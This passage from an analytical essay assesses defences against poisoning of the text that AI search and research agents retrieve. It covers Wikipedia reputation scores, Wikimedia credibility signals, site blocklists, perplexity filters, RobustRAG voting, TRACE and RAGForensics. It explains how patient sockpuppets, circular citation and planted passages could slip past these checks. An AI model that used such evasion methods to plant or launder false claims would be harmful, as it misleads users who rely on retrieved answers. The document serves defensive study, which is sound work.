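The scores also share a weakness with revert-risk models, because both learn from what editors did. An unnoticed falsehood improves its author's reputation. Adler and de Alfaro treat each later editor's decision to leave a passage in place as a vote for it, but an editor can fix a comma in another paragraph without checking the passage. By this measure, the article on the invented Bicholim conflict would have looked more trustworthy each year it stayed up.

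A patient sockpuppet operator can exploit a content-driven reputation system, most obviously by having one account keep another's text so that both gain reputation. *Robust content-driven reputation* (2008) presents an algorithm that prevents this. Under the algorithm, a group of accounts gains reputation only by doing useful work, which means changing articles in a direction consistent with what high-reputation users do. The paper also proves that splitting one contribution among several accounts earns no extra reputation.

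The operator can still build a good record by doing useful work. Each of the later Woodard accounts made dozens of small edits before creating its article. Those edits would have earned little under Adler and de Alfaro's system, which rewards authors in proportion to the size of their contribution, so the operator would have needed to write much more. In 2008 that meant many hours of labour for each account. The AI agent TomWikiAssist did such work for weeks, according to its own blog, which suggests that an operator could now build a good record with little effort.

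### What Wikimedia Enterprise supplies

Besides the revert-risk score, Wikimedia Enterprise now sends customers several other "credibility signals" with each version of an article. They include a flag for new articles that patrollers haven't approved and counts of warning tags such as "citation needed". The data also include the editor's record and any protection on the page. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Parsed references with scoring models* adds scores for missing or risky references.

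| Signal | What it measures | What it would probably show for a patient sockpuppet |
|---|---|---|
| Revert risk | Estimated chance that someone will revert the edit | A low score, if the sentence is neat |
| Editor's record | Number of edits, date of the first one, special rights | A long and ordinary history |
| New-article flag | Whether search engines should skip the page | Nothing, if the edit is to an old article |
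| Warning tags | How many doubts editors have marked (English only) | Nothing until somebody doubts the sentence |
| Protection | Which accounts may edit the page | Nothing, if the account is old enough to edit it |
| Reference need | Whether the text needs more citations | A low score, if the sentence has a footnote |

These signals should help catch crude edits by new accounts, but a holding period catches many of the same edits. If a one-day hold and a revert-risk threshold each stopped 80% of bad edits, together they would stop 96% only if they worked independently. Since both mainly catch crude edits, the combined figure would probably be closer to 80%.

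Wikimedia doesn't present the signals as a test of truth. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* states that they are not "filters, rankings, or value judgements". Another Wikimedia Enterprise article explains that trust in an edit can grow only over several revisions, even when the edit comes from the most trusted editor. WikiTrust is based on a similar idea, but the signals the article describes mostly concern the newest edit and the page as a whole. A customer who wants to know how long a sentence has survived would have to work it out from the revision history.

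The same article unintentionally illustrates the drawback of relying on the scores. Its sample data come from an edit to the page on the 2024 Summer Olympics by someone with 1,632 edits and nearly two years' experience. The editor had tried to simplify one cell in the summary box, and the model gave the edit a 72% chance of being reverted. A customer who skipped every edit predicted to be reverted would have skipped this one. One example can't establish the overall error rate, but the problem is consistent with the Romanian volunteers' experience with high-scoring edits.

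Scores can also be missing. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata*, which had activity in January 2026, describes work to add them to the Wikidata database. If the scoring service fails, the system sends the edit without a score. Customers therefore have to decide in advance whether to accept or hold unscored edits, and accepting them would leave customers unprotected whenever the service is down.

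The data also include the number of people watching a page. This may be more useful against a patient operator than anything about the account, because the operator controls the account's history but has much less control over who is watching. A company could hold edits for a day on a page with hundreds of watchers and for a month on a page with none. Nobody seems to have tested this, and inactive watchers would inflate the count.

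### Filtering what an agent retrieves

Most of these defences need a public revision history, so they don't work for Reddit, YouTube or a new website. For those sources, a company has to act on the text a search returns. Zhang and colleagues tested several ways to do this with their deep-research agents.

The simplest defence was to block editable sites. Co-STORM wrote reports on all 176 questions with and without access to eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. A language model then graded the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. Blocking the sites lowered the average grade from 4.30 to 4.26. Co-STORM didn't search more to make up for the lost pages, so its reports drew on an average of 10.2 pages instead of 12.5 and were about 6% shorter.

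Taken at face value, a fall of 0.04 is a very small loss in exchange for stopping the attack. Zhang and colleagues caution that the grades mostly reflect how well the underlying model writes, and that their measure of source variety doesn't fully capture what is distinctive about first-hand accounts. But this leaves little support for the statement in the paper's summary that blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports". The loss may be large but undetected by the grader, or it may be small. A better test would be to ask people who had cancelled the internet service or eaten at the restaurants which reports were more useful.

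The harm to answers would also depend on the question. Most of these topics called for consumer advice, where Reddit supplied most of the blocked pages. Blocking Wikipedia could do more harm to answers about history or geography. A fixed blocklist also misses any editable site that isn't on it, and new websites like Stoner's.

A company could instead ask a language model to check each retrieved passage for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how well this works, but they calculated that checking only passages from editable sites would increase the agents' language model calls by 7% to 11%, and checking every passage would increase them by 33% to 61%. Checking only editable sites would again miss text planted on ordinary websites. A small classifier would need less computation per passage, but nobody has the labelled examples to train one, and it might discard honest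 posts that happen to recommend a brand.

Perplexity filters use even fewer resources. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Garbled text has high perplexity, so these filters can catch attacks that use strings of nonsense to manipulate the retrieval software. Zhang and colleagues used three measures of this kind to compare 300 passages containing their planted text with 300 genuine passages of the same length.

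The planted passages were less surprising than the genuine ones, so a filter that removed the most surprising text would have thrown out real people's posts and kept the advertising. Removing the least surprising text instead would penalise people who write well, and it wouldn't help much, because the best of the three measures had an AUC of only 0.675, where guessing would score 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of poisoning in the finished reports. They compared each poisoned report with a clean report on the same question, scoring their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The average was 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent. Pairs of clean reports on different questions about the same topic scored only 0.72 to 0.80, so the poisoned reports did not stand out.

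The comparison is a little unfair, since reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different ones. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. The conclusion probably still holds, because the planted text changes only a sentence or two, and a score for the whole report can't be used to identify which sentence is false. A useful check would have to take each claim separately and look for support elsewhere.

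### Answering by vote

A system can also limit how much any one passage influences the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer the question from each group separately, and combines the answers.

Suppose a search about the lighthouse returns six passages, and one contains the false claim that it closed in 1962. RobustRAG might split them into three groups of two and have the model answer from each group separately. The model may answer that the lighthouse closed in 1962 from the group with the false passage, but it answers that the lighthouse is still in use from the other two, so the correct answer wins by two votes to one. If the model had read all six passages together, the false one could have influenced the whole answer.

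Counting votes is harder when answers are sentences, because differently worded answers, such as "still in use" and "it remains a working lighthouse", can mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG picks out the keywords in each answer and counts each keyword once per group, so repeating a keyword in a planted passage doesn't raise its count. It then gives the model only the most common keywords and asks for a final answer. Another version combines the groups' predictions as the model chooses each word. Each prediction is a probability between 0 and 1, which limits how much one group can change the result.

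Xiang and colleagues could prove that some of RobustRAG's answers would stay correct whatever the planted passages contained. On one set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly with no planted passages, and an ordinary system answered 69%. The researchers could guarantee a correct answer under attack for 38% of the questions with RobustRAG and for none with the ordinary system. Their tests mostly allowed one planted passage among ten. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of known attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

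The main drawback is the extra computing, because the model answers once for each group and then again at the end. It may also do worse on questions that need facts from several passages if those passages end up in different groups. The tests used models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5, but the guarantee comes from the counting method and doesn't depend on the model's ability to spot lies.

Xiang and colleagues point out that this defence needs more useful honest passages than planted ones, because otherwise even a person reading them all couldn't find the right answer. For a claim such as Stoner's card-game championship, which no other page covers, there are no honest passages to outnumber the planted ones.

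Circular citation also makes the vote unreliable. Suppose the search returns five pages: the invented local-history website, the Wikipedia article that cites it, a travel site that copied Wikipedia, and two independent pages that say the lighthouse is in use. The false claim wins by three to two if each page has one vote, but loses by two to one if each origin has one vote. The guarantee assumes a limit on the number of planted passages, which copying can easily exceed.

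A system could therefore group pages with a common origin before it counts. Links between pages, shared wording and publication dates would help to identify them. This would be harder when somebody has reworded or translated the copies, and there can be many copies, judging by Miller's 437 links to one organisation's material. RobustRAG groups passages that are next to each other in the search results, rather than those with a common origin.

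Another method treats agreement between passages as a warning sign. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a program that calculates which words in each passage would most influence the model's answer and raises an alarm if the same words turn up in several passages. In its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected over 90% of attacks for nearly all the models tested. These attacks placed five passages supporting the same false answer in the database.

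Honest sources also agree with each other, which can lead TRACE to raise false alarms. With a more balanced setting, it did so for 13% of ordinary questions, but for 39% of those where at least three honest passages directly supported the right answer. Only 17 questions were in this second group, so the exact rate is uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that TRACE can't determine whether agreement is innocent. Both TRACE, which treats agreement as suspicious, and RobustRAG, which relies on it, would do better if they could distinguish five independent sources from one source copied five times.

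### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

When a false answer has already reached a user, the company can still remove its cause. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system called RAGForensics that starts from a user's report of a wrong answer. It works as follows:

- The system retrieves the five passages that best match the user's question.
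- A language model reads each one and judges whether it pushes towards the reported answer.
- The system removes the passages that do and searches again, until five passages remain that don't.

The researchers tested the method with three attacks on three sets of questions, using 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified at least 97.4% of passages correctly in every combination. It did nearly as well when the planted passages also contained the correct answer or claimed to support it. If the system still gives the same wrong answer after the clean-up, the error probably came from the model rather than a planted passage.

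The method depends on the report being right. The researchers instruct the language model to consider only whether a passage supports the reported answer, not whether the passage is true. If someone reported the correct answer about the lighthouse as wrong, RAGForensics would presumably remove the passages saying that the lighthouse is still in use. A company that acted on reports automatically would give attackers a way to delete true text, so someone has to check each report first.

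Traceback also depends on somebody noticing the error. A person who asks about the lighthouse usually doesn't know the answer, and a confident reply with a link gives them little reason to complain. So traceback is likely to work best on subjects that many users know first-hand. It also applies only to stored passages, not to what a model learned in training.

Finding the passage on Wikipedia can lead to more false text, because the page's history shows which account added it and that account's other edits can then be checked. Some of Magnus's fibs were found this way. If the company told Wikipedia's editors, they could correct the article for everyone, including other AI companies. Checked reports would make up for some of the corrections lost when people read a chatbot's answer instead of the page, but unchecked reports would add to the volunteers' work.
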